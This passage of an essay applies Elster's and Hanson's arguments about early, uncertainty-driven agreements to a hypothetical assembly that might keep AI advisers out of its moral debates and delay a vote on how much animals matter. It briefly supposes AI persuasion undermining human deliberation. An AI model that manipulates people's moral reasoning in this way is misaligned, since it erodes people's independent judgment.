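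He also gives a reason for making some agreements early that doesn't depend on compromised judgment. Nobody yet knows who will end up with the most power, so people have a reason to promise each other decent treatment. The winners will lose that reason once the result is clear. Elster's complaint about majorities that bind others has less force against such a promise, because nobody making it can be sure which side they will be on.

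The assembly could make that kind of agreement this year without settling how much animals matter. Its members could promise to respect each other's interests, keep AI advisers out of their moral debates for now, and postpone the vote. They would need a rule for ending the delay, and Hanson's warning applies to that rule. If ending the delay takes a consensus, a minority could block the vote forever. If the delay ends automatically after ten years, the members may have to vote before anyone has found a way to protect their deliberation from AI persuasion.
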